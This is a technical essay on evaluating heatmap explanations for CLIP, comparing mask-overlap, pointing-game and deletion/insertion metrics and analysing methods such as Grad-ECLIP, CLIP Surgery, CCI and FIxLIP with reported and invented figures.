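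Zhao and colleagues describe their localization tests as "mainly a rationalization of the CLIP prediction, rather than a faithfulness metric". But they conclude from the pointing game that the pixels important to CLIP lie inside the object. This follows only if Grad-ECLIP's hottest points are the pixels CLIP relies on, and the pointing game can't establish that.

### The assumption that the model relies on the object

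Mask-based measures can test an explanation only if the model relies on the object. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) states this assumption and adds that when a model does use context, a faithful map should highlight that context. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) points out that a method that forces heat onto the foreground will therefore score higher whatever the model does.

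Two of these papers interpret nearly the same observation in opposite ways. The 2016 pointing-game paper showed a map for "sink" that was hottest on the faucet and counted this as a failure, in which the network's attention "falsely focuses" on something that often appears with sinks. The 2020 paper found that an object detector's maps for sinks were also hot just above the sink, and concluded that the detector had learned to use the faucet, which the dataset's labels don't include in the sink. Either reading could be right for its own network. Covering the faucet and running the network again would help decide, but the pointing game records a miss either way.

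Some researchers try to make this assumption safer by excluding the model's mistakes. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) calculates its localization measures only for objects that the model detected correctly. This removes cases where the model confused the target with something else, but a correct detection can also depend on context.

The water ouzel that CLIP identified correctly, probably with help from the surrounding water, is an example. Suppose the nine-patch example shows an ouzel in the middle row and a stream in the other six patches, and that hiding each patch lowers CLIP's score in proportion to the patch's heat. The original map is then exactly right about what CLIP used, but it still gets a score contrast of −40, misses in the pointing game and has only 18% of its heat on the object. The flipped map does better on every measure,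 even though it is exactly wrong about what CLIP used.

Choe and colleagues prove a related result about a map that gives each patch the true probability that an image containing such a patch belongs to the category. A threshold can separate object from background perfectly on this map only if every object patch is at least as strongly associated with the category as every background patch. For example, the probability might be 0.9 for a duck's head, 0.6 for water and 0.3 for a duck's feet, because many duck photographs show water but hide the feet. Any threshold low enough to include the feet would then also include the water. An error-free map of the evidence could therefore still fail to match the object mask.

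A low score is hard to interpret when nobody knows what the model uses, as in Akter and colleagues' study of brain scans. Their classifiers identified pituitary tumours with more than 94% accuracy, yet the hottest point of the map fell on the tumour less than 13% of the time. The maps may have been wrong, or the classifiers may have been relying on other parts of the scan, since earlier research had found that the type of tumour in this dataset can be predicted from areas outside the tumour.

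### When overlap is a reasonable guide

The assumption is often roughly true, and researchers can check it. Changing the background hardly affected CLIP's recognition of chimpanzees, so a heatmap for "chimpanzee" that highlights the trees is probably wrong about which pixels mattered, and a low score in the pointing game would be a fair warning. *Saliency-R1* (2026) shows how to use noise for the check, with a vision-language model trained with a reward for heatmaps that match the relevant region. Noise on the foreground hurt this model more than it hurt the original, and noise on the background hurt it less. This is evidence, independent of how the heatmaps looked, that the training had changed what the model relied on.

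A check of how much CLIP relies on the background has to use the same model and similar pictures, because that reliance varies with both. Even for chimpanzees, overlap is better at detecting a badly wrong map than at choosing between two good ones. If the trees contribute 10% of CLIP's score, a map that gives them no heat overlaps better with the animal's mask than one that shows their contribution correctly. The pointing game is probably the safer measure, since it doesn't require heat on parts of the animal that CLIP may not need.

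Researchers could report overlap separately for categories in which the object clearly drives the score and those in which it doesn't. A faithful method should do well on chimpanzees and noticeably worse on water ouzels. Doing equally well on both would suggest that the method finds the named object whether or not CLIP relied on it.

Some uses of a heatmap only require it to find the object. Choe and colleagues treat localization as a task in its own right because drawing boxes and masks by hand is expensive. Li and colleagues used CLIP Surgery's maps to replace a person's clicks in the Segment Anything Model, a program that outlines whatever a user points to. They labeled the points with heat above 0.8 as the object and an equal number of the coldest points as background. Mask overlap is the right test for these uses, and a flipped map would be acceptable if it found the object.

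Success at this task doesn't by itself show what CLIP relied on. Chen and colleagues nevertheless subtitled their paper "What objects is CLIP looking at?" and called object detection a "direct measurement" of their heatmaps. Their results show that gScoreCAM is good at finding the object named in the prompt. This answers their question only if CLIP was looking at that object.

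## What deletion and insertion tests measure

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two tests that check a heatmap against the model instead of an object mask. The deletion test removes pixels, hottest first. The insertion test starts from an image without detail and restores pixels in the same order. The model scores the image again after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test.

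### From a heatmap to a number

Petsiuk and colleagues plotted the probability of the network's predicted class against the fraction of pixels changed. The score is the area under this curve, where lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion.

Zhao and colleagues adapted the tests to CLIP. Each step changes 0.5% of the pixels, which is about one 16-by-16 patch in a 224-pixel image. The test stops after 100 steps, when half the image has changed. At each step they measure CLIP's accuracy over the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, and they combine the two curves into one number:

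IMD = (1/100) Σₙ (A_ins(n) − A_del(n))

A_ins(n) and A_del(n) are the accuracies after n steps of insertion and deletion. Researchers still use the difference between them to measure faithfulness, for example in *Learn to Rank* (2026).

Suppose each photograph in a set has four regions of equal size: a horse's head, its body, grass and sky. One heatmap ranks the regions in that order, and another ranks them in reverse. Both tests fill missing regions in the same way. The accuracies below are invented.

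| Regions changed | Deletion, horse first | Insertion, horse first | Deletion, sky first | Insertion, sky first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

The horse-first map has an IMD of 0.18, and the sky-first map has exactly −0.18. Deleting the head and body leaves the same picture as inserting the sky and grass, so reversing the order swaps the two averages. Flipping a map therefore raises its IMD only if the model responds better to the flipped order, whereas flipping can raise a map's overlap with a mask regardless of how the model responds.

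The symmetry disappears when the test stops halfway, as it does in the CLIP version. Over steps 1 and 2, the horse-first map has an IMD of 0.15 and the sky-first map −0.50, so the two opposite orders average −0.175 instead of zero. A random order should therefore score below zero, because deletion leaves at least half the picture visible and insertion shows at most half. A map with a negative IMD may still be better than chance.

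### Scores for CLIP heatmaps

The figures below are for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. The researchers drew each map for the true category and measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the true category has the highest score.

| Heatmap | Deletion area | Insertion area | IMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 |
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 |
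| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 | 0.237 |

Raw attention shows where the class token attends in the last layer, and Rollout combines the attention maps of all layers. MaskCLIP compares the text with the last layer's value vectors. CLIP Surgery, which is not in the table, falls between MaskCLIP and Grad-ECLIP. The CCI row comes from Agarwal and colleagues, and its IMD is the difference between their insertion and deletion areas.

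Grad-CAM's result is the most relevant to background highlighting. Its maps for ViT-B/16 had a negative mSC in Li and colleagues' 2023 tests, and in Zhao and colleagues' tests the maps' hottest point fell on the object only 18.5% of the time. Removing the pixels these maps ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing Grad-ECLIP's top-ranked pixels did, and restoring them raised it less. So at least one kind of map that tends to highlight the background did badly on deletion and insertion tests.

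Grad-CAM also did badly on COCO, where the test was whether CLIP could still match photographs with their captions. Its top-1 IMD was the lowest of all the methods, at −0.069 for finding the image and −0.101 for finding the caption. Captions can describe the surroundings as well as the object, so one might have expected a map that favours scenery to do relatively better here.

These results are evidence against Grad-CAM's maps more than against background highlighting in general. The two groups used different images and may have set up Grad-CAM differently. Zhao and colleagues also describe its maps as noisy, and noise alone could lower the score.

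CCI's lead is large, but some of it may come from differences between the two studies. Agarwal and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with random noise and started insertion from a blank canvas. Their figures for the older methods match those of Zhao and colleagues to as many digits as both papers report, so Agarwal and colleagues probably copied the figures instead of rerunning the methods. If the earlier tests used a different fill, the CCI row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

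Imran and Lee (2025), in *Multi-Modal Interpretability for Enhanced Localization in Vision-Language Models*, seem to have copied the same figures. They say they used ViT-B/32, but their Grad-ECLIP row matches the ViT-B/16 results. They claim a deletion area 17.2% lower than Grad-ECLIP's and an insertion area 21.5% better. But in their table, the deletion area is about 5% lower (0.2346 against 0.2464) and the insertion area is slightly worse. Their method therefore can't be ranked with any confidence.

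The significance tests are also weaker evidence than their p-values suggest. Zhao and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for many of Grad-ECLIP's leads, using a t-test that pairs Grad-ECLIP with the competing method at each step of the curve. Neighbouring steps are far from independent because they differ by only 0.5% of the pixels, and the test ignores variation between images. With 50,000 images, a gap as large as the one between Grad-ECLIP and Grad-CAM is very unlikely to be due to chance, but testing smaller gaps requires comparing the methods image by image.

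### The missing similarity map and random order

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Agarwal and colleagues tested the plain patch-text similarity map, although the dispute is mainly about that map. The most similar method in the table is MaskCLIP, but it uses value vectors in place of the final patch tokens, and its hottest point fell on the object 40.4% of the time, more than twice as often as Grad-CAM's. Its positive IMD is therefore weak evidence about a map that ranks the object near the bottom.

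The tables also don't include results for a random order, so they can't show which methods beat chance. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by running its version of the test over the full range, where a random order scores zero. It compares its method with Grad-ECLIP and two others, but not with the similarity map.

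*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which tested several networks on industrial images, shows why a random order of pixels is a useful baseline. For a ResNet, Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.486, only slightly better than the 0.498 for a random order. For a DenseNet, another convolutional network, Grad-CAM was worse than random (0.544 against 0.508). Rollout was much better than random (0.221 against 0.480), so it clearly contained information about what its model used. Rollout had the worst deletion area in the CLIP table, so a method's rank on one model doesn't carry over to another.

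Some established methods also score below a random baseline on ordinary photographs. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) includes such a baseline in its insertion results for 2,000 ImageNet images. Occlusion, which hides one square of the image at a time and records the drop in the prediction, scored below the baseline in three of the four settings.

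A random order of single pixels would be a poor control for CLIP. A heatmap from ViT-B/16 is a 14-by-14 grid enlarged to the size of the image, so following its order removes pixels in clumps. Removing single pixels at random speckles the whole image, which could damage recognition more than removing a few clumps. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also says random removal can add patterns that confuse the model, so it isn't always the weakest order. A fairer control would be a 14-by-14 grid of random values, enlarged like the real maps.

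The missing experiment would take little compute, because a similarity map needs only one forward pass. A researcher could run the same test over the full range on the similarity map, its flipped copy and several random grids. If the similarity map scored below the random grids and its flipped copy scored above them, the original would be ranking pixels backwards. If the original scored above the random grids, its highlighted backgrounds would deserve more trust than they get in the repair papers. Scores close to random would suggest that the map's ranking of patches has little to do with which pixels CLIP uses.

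### What goes in place of a deleted pixel

A deletion test has to replace the removed pixels with something, and the model may react to the replacement. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region restored onto a blank canvas, which a classifier might take for a balloon. So they started insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which raised the scores of all methods. They used a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often work out what a small blurred patch contained.

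Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much the replacement for deleted patches affects predictions. They blacked out 16-by-16 patches of ImageNet photographs and tracked the predictions of a ResNet-50. When they blacked out a random half of the patches, many of its predictions were maze, crossword puzzle or carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when they blacked out the least relevant patches first. They then tested a small vision transformer, ViT-S, by dropping the tokens of the missing patches, which required no replacement. It kept its original predictions much longer, and when a prediction changed, the new one was usually related to the old one.

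For the ResNet, this bias made a deletion test useless. Jain and colleagues used maps from LIME, a method that hides random combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the results. They removed the patches ranked highest by the ResNet's own maps, by maps from a second copy of the ResNet, by maps from the transformer, and by random maps. All four sets of removals changed the ResNet's answers at about the same rate. When they ran the same test on the transformer by dropping tokens, removals based on its own maps changed the most answers, and random removals changed few.

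These networks were ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so the results don't give the size of the bias in CLIP. They are mildly reassuring about tests on CLIP's vision-transformer versions, but tests on its ResNet versions deserve more suspicion. Even when Jain and colleagues blacked out image patches, ViT-S was much less affected than the ResNet, although dropping tokens worked better still.

The fill can also distort a comparison between object and background. Blacking out a horse leaves a horse-shaped hole, and CLIP might recognise the outline, which would make the horse look less important than it is. Covering the field with noise surrounds an intact horse with a strange texture, which might lower accuracy even if the field did not help CLIP. Blurring the field may leave it recognisable, since Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what was in photographs they had blurred all over.

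CCI does not need to fill in pixels, but Agarwal and colleagues score its maps with a test that fills the deleted pixels with noise. Each step of the test changes about one patch, so a test for CLIP's vision transformers could drop tokens at every step instead of filling pixels, although the remaining tokens would then get more attention.

An older solution, ROAR (remove and retrain), was proposed by Hooker and colleagues in 2018. It trains new copies of a network on images with pixels removed, so that the gaps no longer look unusual. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, retraining made it possible to tell the ResNet's own maps from random ones. But the retrained network may not rely on the same things as the original, and retraining CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs would be very expensive. A later method, ROAD (remove and debias), avoids retraining by filling each deleted pixel with a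 noisy average of its neighbours. For vision transformers, Jain and colleagues found that retraining made little difference as long as they dropped the tokens for the deleted patches.

### What the curves leave out

Deletion and insertion tests use only the order in which a heatmap ranks the pixels. Suppose one map gives the horse 0.9 and the grass 0.1, while another gives them 0.9 and 0.89. The deletion test removes the horse first for both maps, and they get the same IMD, although the second suggests that CLIP relies on the grass nearly as much as on the horse. The tests can therefore show that a map ranks the background and the object in the wrong order, but not how much the background contributes.

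Accuracy and the CLIP score can also depend most on different parts of an image. Suppose a photograph scores 0.27 for "horse" and 0.23 for "cow", and the grass contributes 0.10 to each score. The horse contributes 0.05 to "horse" and 0.01 to "cow". A faithful map of the "horse" score would rank the grass above the horse. But deleting the grass lowers both scores by 0.10 and leaves the predicted category unchanged, while deleting the horse makes the two categories tie. A deletion test based on accuracy would therefore rate this map poorly, even though it correctly ranks the two regions by their contribution to the "horse" score. Zhao and colleagues use similarity when they illustrate the test on a single photograph, but their tables use accuracy.

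The tests would also give a low score to a map that correctly highlights a background token in which the network has stored a summary of the horse, because deleting the grass pixels beneath that token would have little effect.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that results also depend on a map's shape, with sharper maps doing better on deletion and more spread-out maps doing better on insertion. The paper favors deletion because it starts from the real photograph, whereas insertion starts from an artificial image. IMD weights the two equally. Studies also differ in how much of the image they change. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) lists studies that change 3.6%, 30% and 50% of the pixels, though most change all of them.

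These choices can change which method looks best. In *Less is More*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested the larger CLIP ViT-L on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that it had classified correctly. They filled missing regions with black, continued until they had changed the whole image, and tracked the model's confidence. The first three columns below use these tests, and the difference is calculated from the deletion and insertion areas. The last column, μFidelity, is the correlation between the importance a map gives to parts of the image and the drop in the model's score when those parts are removed.

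| Heatmap | Deletion area | Insertion area | Insertion minus deletion | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.137 | 0.478 | 0.341 | 0.321 |
| RISE | 0.162 | 0.535 | 0.373 | 0.324 |
| LIMA | 0.093 | 0.744 | 0.652 | 0.333 |

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the heatmap method RISE along with the tests. RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to masks that left the model confident. Zhao and colleagues considered its CLIP maps the worst of those they looked at, and they left RISE out of their tables because it is slow. Here, RISE beats Grad-ECLIP overall.

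LIMA, the method from *Less is More*, is far ahead on insertion but barely ahead on μFidelity. It ranks regions one at a time, using an objective that rewards a strong model response to the regions chosen so far and a weak response to the rest. Insertion and deletion measure almost the same two things, so LIMA should do well on them. The size of its lead is therefore poor evidence that it explains the model better in general, though this doesn't make its ranking wrong, since those responses are real. RISE and CCI have a milder version of the same advantage because both make their maps by hiding parts of the image.

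These tests can reveal what overlap with masks can't, as in one of LIMA's examples, where LanguageBind, another network that matches images with text, was given a photograph of a clownfish. A rival map seemed to locate the fish better, but the model didn't respond as the map's highlighted regions appeared. LIMA's map included some of the surrounding background along with the fish, and the model recognised the fish when those regions were visible. The rival map would probably have overlapped more with a mask of the fish.

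Using a test to choose a method's settings can also change what the method explains. Zhao and colleagues summed Grad-ECLIP maps from several layers. On COCO image retrieval, the IMD was 0.033 with the last layer alone, −0.044 with the last four and −0.183 with the last eight, so they kept only the last. Yet Gandelsman and colleagues had found that the last four attention layers all matter to OpenCLIP's classifications, so the setting with the best IMD leaves out layers that contribute to the score. Zhao and colleagues think that earlier layers add noise. The approximations behind Grad-ECLIP may also be less accurate in those layers.

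### When object and background provide the same evidence

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a photograph of a horse in a field has a CLIP score of 0.30 for "horse". Hiding the horse lowers the score to 0.22, hiding the field lowers it to 0.27, and hiding both lowers it to 0.10. The separate drops of 0.08 and 0.03 add up to 0.11, but hiding both lowers the score by 0.20. Hiding the field lowers the score by only 0.03 when the horse is visible, but by 0.12 when the horse is already hidden. Each region partly makes up for the loss of the other, so removing one at a time understates how much CLIP relies on the two together.

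Deletion and insertion remove or restore regions cumulatively, so their curves do pass through the state in which both are missing. But IMD doesn't reveal the redundancy. If the test tracks the score and averages over all three steps from zero to two regions changed, the horse-first order has an IMD of

((0.10 + 0.27 + 0.30) − (0.30 + 0.22 + 0.10)) / 3 ≈ 0.017

The IMD depends only on the score with just the horse visible (0.27) and the score with just the field visible (0.22), because the other terms cancel. It would be the same if hiding both regions had left the score at 0.19. In that case, the drops from hiding each region separately would add up to the drop from hiding both, and there would be no redundancy.

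Baniecki and colleagues address this with FIxLIP, a method that gives values to pairs of regions as well as to single ones. It treats image patches and words as players in a cooperative game, whose payoff is the CLIP score when only some of them are visible. For a set M of visible patches and words, it approximates the score as

s(M) ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

The first sum covers everything in M, and the second covers every pair in M. In the horse example, e₀ is 0.10, the horse adds 0.17 and the field adds 0.12. Together they add only 0.20, so the pair's term is −0.09. It is negative because the horse and the field provide overlapping evidence.

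To find the values, FIxLIP hides random sets of patches and words and fits the formula to the resulting scores by least squares. A setting p gives the probability that each patch or word stays visible. A high p keeps most of the image intact, which reduces the problem of unnatural inputs. Baniecki and colleagues also show how to turn the result back into an ordinary heatmap, in which each patch i gets

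eᵢ + p Σⱼ eᵢⱼ

In the horse example, p = 1 gives 0.08 for the horse and 0.03 for the field, the same as hiding each region from the full image, and the field's share of the total is 27%. At p = 0 the values are 0.17 and 0.12, the same as showing each region alone, and the field's share is 41%. At p = 0.5 they are 0.125 and 0.075, and its share is 37.5%. All three results are correct for the same model and photograph, but an ordinary heatmap can show only one of them.

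Baniecki and colleagues tested how well each explanation predicted the order of CLIP's scores for partly hidden inputs. Their method, FIxLIP, did better than rival methods, which reached a correlation of only about 0.5. Some advantage is expected because FIxLIP fits its values to inputs hidden in the same way. It also beat the rival methods on insertion and deletion curves for 1,000 COCO pairs, and it could find patches and words whose removal raised the score. Its faithfulness fell for models with more patches.

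Another test combined four photographs into one image and measured how well each explanation matched words to the right photographs. A random explanation scores 0.25.

| Explanation | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| FIxLIP (p = 0.7) | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.92 |

Grad-ECLIP scored low with four names mostly because it gives each patch a single value, which can't show which word the patch goes with. XCLIP, which gives values only to pairs of a word and a patch, did best with four names but badly on the insertion and deletion curves. So a method can evidently match words to the right photographs and still predict poorly what happens when parts of the input are removed. The test with four names also assumes that CLIP connects each word with its own photograph, so, like overlap with a mask, it partly measures whether a heatmap matches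 what people expect.

The added detail takes a lot of computation. A ViT-B/16 input with 196 patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs, and Baniecki and colleagues used more than a million masked combinations of image and text for each explanation. They can reduce the number of pairs by considering only the patches and words that seem most important on their own, but this could miss some redundancy because a patch that largely duplicates another may look unimportant by itself.

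For background highlighting, the most useful quantity would be the sum of all pair values between object patches and background patches. A strongly negative sum would mean that horse and field largely substitute for each other. CLIP could then match the field to "horse" almost as well with the animal hidden, and moving the horse to a car park would barely lower its score.

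## Whether segmentation-tuned fixes trade faithfulness for plausibility

CLIP Surgery's maps overlap with object masks better than any others in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. In deletion and insertion tests, the same maps do fairly well for ImageNet labels but badly for COCO captions. We can't judge whether CLIP Surgery makes the heatmaps more faithful or only tidier without knowing what it changes in the network.

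### How CLIP Surgery draws its map

Li and colleagues leave CLIP's ordinary computation alone and build a second path beside it. In ViT-B/16, the second path starts at block 7 of 12 with a copy of the tokens. At that block and every later one, it adds the output of a changed attention step, which compares value vectors with each other instead of comparing queries with keys:

output of token i = Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(β vᵢ · vⱼ) vⱼ

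The number β is a scaling factor. A patch's value vector tends to be most similar to itself and to the value vectors of patches with similar content, so a horse patch collects information mainly from other horse patches. Each changed step takes its input from the ordinary path, so the changes don't build up from block to block. When Li and colleagues instead changed several blocks of a single path, the maps for PASCAL Context were still inverted, with an mSC of −7.7. With two paths, the mSC was 32.3.

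The second path also skips the feed-forward networks. Li and colleagues compared each network's output for the class token with the text, and found that the last network's output matched the correct labels less well than CLIP's final embedding matches wrong ones. Skipping these networks raised the mSC from 32.3 to 34.3.

The last step subtracts what different labels have in common. If p̂ᵢ is the final token for patch i on the second path and t₁ to t_N are the labels, the heat for label t before rescaling is

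Hᵢ(t) = cos(p̂ᵢ, t) − (1/N) Σₖ wₖ cos(p̂ᵢ, tₖ)

The weights wₖ average 1 and are higher for labels that match the whole image well, but the weights vary little. With the published setting, a label with a CLIP score of 0.30 gets only about 1.2 times the weight of a label with a score of 0.20. The method therefore subtracts something close to the patch's average similarity to all the labels. When there is only one text, it subtracts the patch's similarity to an empty text.

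Most of the improvement comes from the second path, which raised mIoU on PASCAL Context from 15.8% to 43.5%. The subtraction then raised mIoU to 46.3%.

### The objection that CLIP Surgery changes the computation

The objection to using these maps as explanations is that they come from a second path that does not contribute to the score, which CLIP computes from the class token on the ordinary path. Changing the query matrix in the last layer would change which patches the class token attends to, and so the score, but it would not change the second path. The map therefore can't show whether the class token attends to the horse or the grass in that layer.

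Li and colleagues also used object masks to judge their design. Their ablations for the second path report only mSC, so a change that made the maps more faithful but less centred on the object would have scored worse.

They say their goal is to explain the original CLIP, and they stress that they add no layers and do no training. The second path does use CLIP's own weights, and at each block it mixes the same value vectors that the class token uses. The score doesn't use the final patch tokens either, so the same objection applies to the unrepaired similarity map, and the repair can hardly have made that map less faithful.

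Some repairs may even make the map more faithful to the score. Lan and colleagues' ClearCLIP uses only the last layer's attention output and drops the residual and the feed-forward network. The patches' residuals in that layer never reach the class token, so dropping them removes a part of the map that did not contribute to the score.

Using CLIP's own weights doesn't make a map faithful to how CLIP uses them. In *SCLIP*, Wang, Mei and Yuille (2023) replaced the last layer's attention with a version that multiplies all tokens by a single matrix and then compares them with each other. They normally reuse CLIP's query and key matrices for this, but several random matrices together also gave very competitive segmentation. So good object maps don't require what the last layer learned about where to attend. As in the randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues, a map that stays good without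 certain learned weights can't explain what those weights do. The value vectors and the text embedding were still CLIP's own, so the maps do reflect what CLIP learned about the content of each patch.

Changing the network isn't a problem in itself. CCI, the method of Agarwal and colleagues, changes the attention by blocking a cluster of patches, then measures the effect on the CLIP score. CLIP Surgery also changes the attention, but it draws its map from the changed tokens without checking the score.

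### The subtraction as a contrastive explanation

A defender could say that the subtraction has a different purpose, which is to explain why the image matches this label and not the others. This is often what people want to know. If grass raises the scores for "horse" and "cow" equally, it doesn't explain why CLIP chose "horse".

The answer then depends on the other labels. Suppose a grass patch has a similarity of 0.25 to "horse", 0.24 to "cow" and 0.15 to "car", while a patch on the horse has 0.14, 0.10 and 0.06. With equal weights, the heat for "horse" is:

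| Labels compared | Grass patch | Horse patch |
|---|---|---|
| "horse" alone, nothing subtracted | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| "horse" and "cow" | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| "horse" and "car" | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The heatmap highlights the horse more than the grass when the alternative label is "cow", and the grass more than the horse when it is "car". Both maps are reasonable, since a field helps distinguish horses from cars more than it helps distinguish horses from cows. But a reader who sees the map without the list of labels can't tell which alternative was used.

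The subtracted part also contributes to the CLIP score. Li and colleagues tried a similar subtraction on the class token to recognise several categories in one photograph. With ViT-B/16, mean average precision on NUS-Wide, a collection of web photographs, rose from 35.6% to 47.2%. Subtracting the same amount from every label's score can't change which label ranks highest within an image, so the gain must come from comparing scores between images. The subtracted part evidently varies from image to image and affects these comparisons. When the raw CLIP score is used to search a photo collection, the ranking depends on this part, and a heatmap without it would leave out some of the reason for the ranking.

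The contrastive reply justifies the subtraction but not the second path, which accounts for about 90% of the mIoU gain on PASCAL Context. A contrastive explanation of CLIP would have to break down the difference between two CLIP scores. Gandelsman and colleagues come closer to this because they subtract average contributions to the class token, and those contributions make up the score.

### The same methods on both kinds of test

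The table lists Zhao and colleagues' mask-overlap results on ImageNet-S and their IMDs, all for ViT-B/16. The COCO test measures how often CLIP ranks the correct image first for a caption, or the correct caption first for an image.

| Heatmap | Mask IoU | IMD, ImageNet labels | IMD, finding the COCO image | IMD, finding the COCO caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.001 | −0.134 | −0.046 | −0.038 |
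| Grad-CAM | 0.125 | −0.074 | −0.069 | −0.101 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.248 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.347 | 0.070 | −0.037 | −0.061 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.287 | 0.137 | 0.033 | 0.051 |
| Grad-ECLIP without spatial weights | 0.331 | 0.118 | 0.001 | −0.009 |

On ImageNet, CLIP Surgery does better than Grad-CAM and MaskCLIP on both mask overlap and IMD, so plausibility and faithfulness rose together. The pointing game agrees with IMD even more closely. Both rank the nine heatmaps that Zhao and colleagues tested in the same order, except that two adjacent ones, MaskCLIP and GAME (a method that combines attention with gradients), swap places. This agreement would be expected if CLIP usually recognises ImageNet photographs mainly by the object, as the experiments with noise suggest.

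CLIP Surgery's lead over MaskCLIP is less secure than it looks in the table. It comes entirely from insertion, where CLIP Surgery has an area of 0.383 and MaskCLIP has 0.334. MaskCLIP is better on deletion (0.285 against 0.312). The lead also disappears when the maps are for the label CLIP predicted and the test tracks top-5 accuracy, which is how often the true label is among CLIP's top five predictions. CLIP Surgery then has an IMD of 0.030 and MaskCLIP has 0.031.

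On COCO, CLIP Surgery falls well behind MaskCLIP. For image retrieval, its deletion area is 0.179, worse than raw attention's 0.171. For caption retrieval, it has the worst deletion area of all the methods (0.238), and its IMD is also lower than raw attention's. Raw attention doesn't use the caption, so it gives the same map for an image whatever the caption is.

On COCO photographs, by contrast, better segmentation does come with lower measured faithfulness. Lan and colleagues cite an mIoU of 16.4% for MaskCLIP and 21.9% for CLIP Surgery on COCO-Stuff, which labels materials such as grass as well as objects. The comparison isn't exact, because segmentation uses category names instead of captions. Li and colleagues also leave out the subtraction for segmentation, since it can't change which label fits a patch best.

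### Whether flat maps explain the poor deletion scores

Zhao and colleagues attribute CLIP Surgery's ImageNet results to its heatmaps having nearly uniform high values across the object. As a result, the deletion test doesn't remove the most important pixels early, but insertion still works well because the heatmap highlights the object.

However, both tests use only the ranking of the pixels, so nearly uniform values do harm only if the small differences between them are largely arbitrary. This is plausible for CLIP Surgery, because value-value attention blends each patch with similar patches, which blurs differences within an object.

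If any half of an object is enough for CLIP to recognise it, ranking the object's patches in an arbitrary order hurts deletion scores much more than insertion scores. Suppose a horse covers 40 patches. Halfway through them, a deletion test with an arbitrary order leaves 20 patches scattered over the whole animal, and CLIP may still recognise it, which worsens the deletion score. An insertion test shows a similar scattering at the halfway point, and there early recognition improves the score.

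A study of ordinary segmentation networks found a similar pattern. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) measured how much a network's confidence in a region fell when they covered the region's highest-scoring pixels (deletion). They also measured how much it rose when they restored those pixels to a blank image (insertion). Maps made by hiding parts of the image did best on deletion. Broader maps tended to do better on insertion, where a gradient method like Grad-CAM did best.

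CCI counts against this explanation, though, because its maps are completely flat within each cluster, yet its deletion areas are the lowest reported: 0.181 on ImageNet and 0.065 for finding COCO images. CLIP Surgery's are 0.312 and 0.179, and a different fill for the deleted pixels is unlikely to explain the whole gap. CCI's clusters can separate one part of an object from another, so a map can be flat within regions and still do well, as long as it ranks the regions usefully.

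The explanation also fits the caption results less well. If CLIP Surgery found the right regions but ranked the pixels within them poorly, its insertion area should still be among the best. For finding the image, it ties with MaskCLIP at 0.142, behind GAME's 0.154, and for finding the caption it is behind both, at 0.177 against MaskCLIP's 0.189. A poor order might hurt insertion here too, since half of a scattered scene may be enough to recognise a horse but not to pick one caption out of thousands. Even then, it is hard to see why the map would do worse than one that ignores the caption.

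The subtraction could also be the cause, since it is designed for a list of labels and a caption has no obvious alternatives, but the results weakly suggest otherwise. Anything that raises the scores of all captions equally cancels out when CLIP compares captions for one image, but not when it compares images for one caption. If removing this shared part were the problem, CLIP Surgery should fall further behind MaskCLIP in finding images than in finding captions. Instead, it is 0.047 behind in finding images and 0.099 behind in finding captions.

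That leaves the second path as a likely cause. A caption such as "a dog is playing with a frisbee" names more than one thing, and a patch can contribute to the match without resembling the whole sentence. MaskCLIP has this problem too, but it doesn't blend patches over several layers. A researcher could check this by running the deletion test on each stage of CLIP Surgery's design, as Li and colleagues did with mSC.

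### Grad-ECLIP with and without its spatial weights

CLIP Surgery differs from MaskCLIP and Grad-ECLIP in many ways, so Zhao and colleagues' ablation of Grad-ECLIP is a cleaner comparison. It changes only the spatial weight λᵢ, which reflects how well the class token's query matches patch i. The ablation sets λᵢ to 1 everywhere and keeps the gradients, value vectors, images and tests the same.

Removing the spatial weights raises mask IoU from 0.287 to 0.331 but lowers the IMD on ImageNet from 0.137 to 0.118. Deletion and insertion both get slightly worse. The proportional loss in IMD is much larger on COCO, where it drops from 0.033 to 0.001 for finding the image and from 0.051 to −0.009 for finding the caption.

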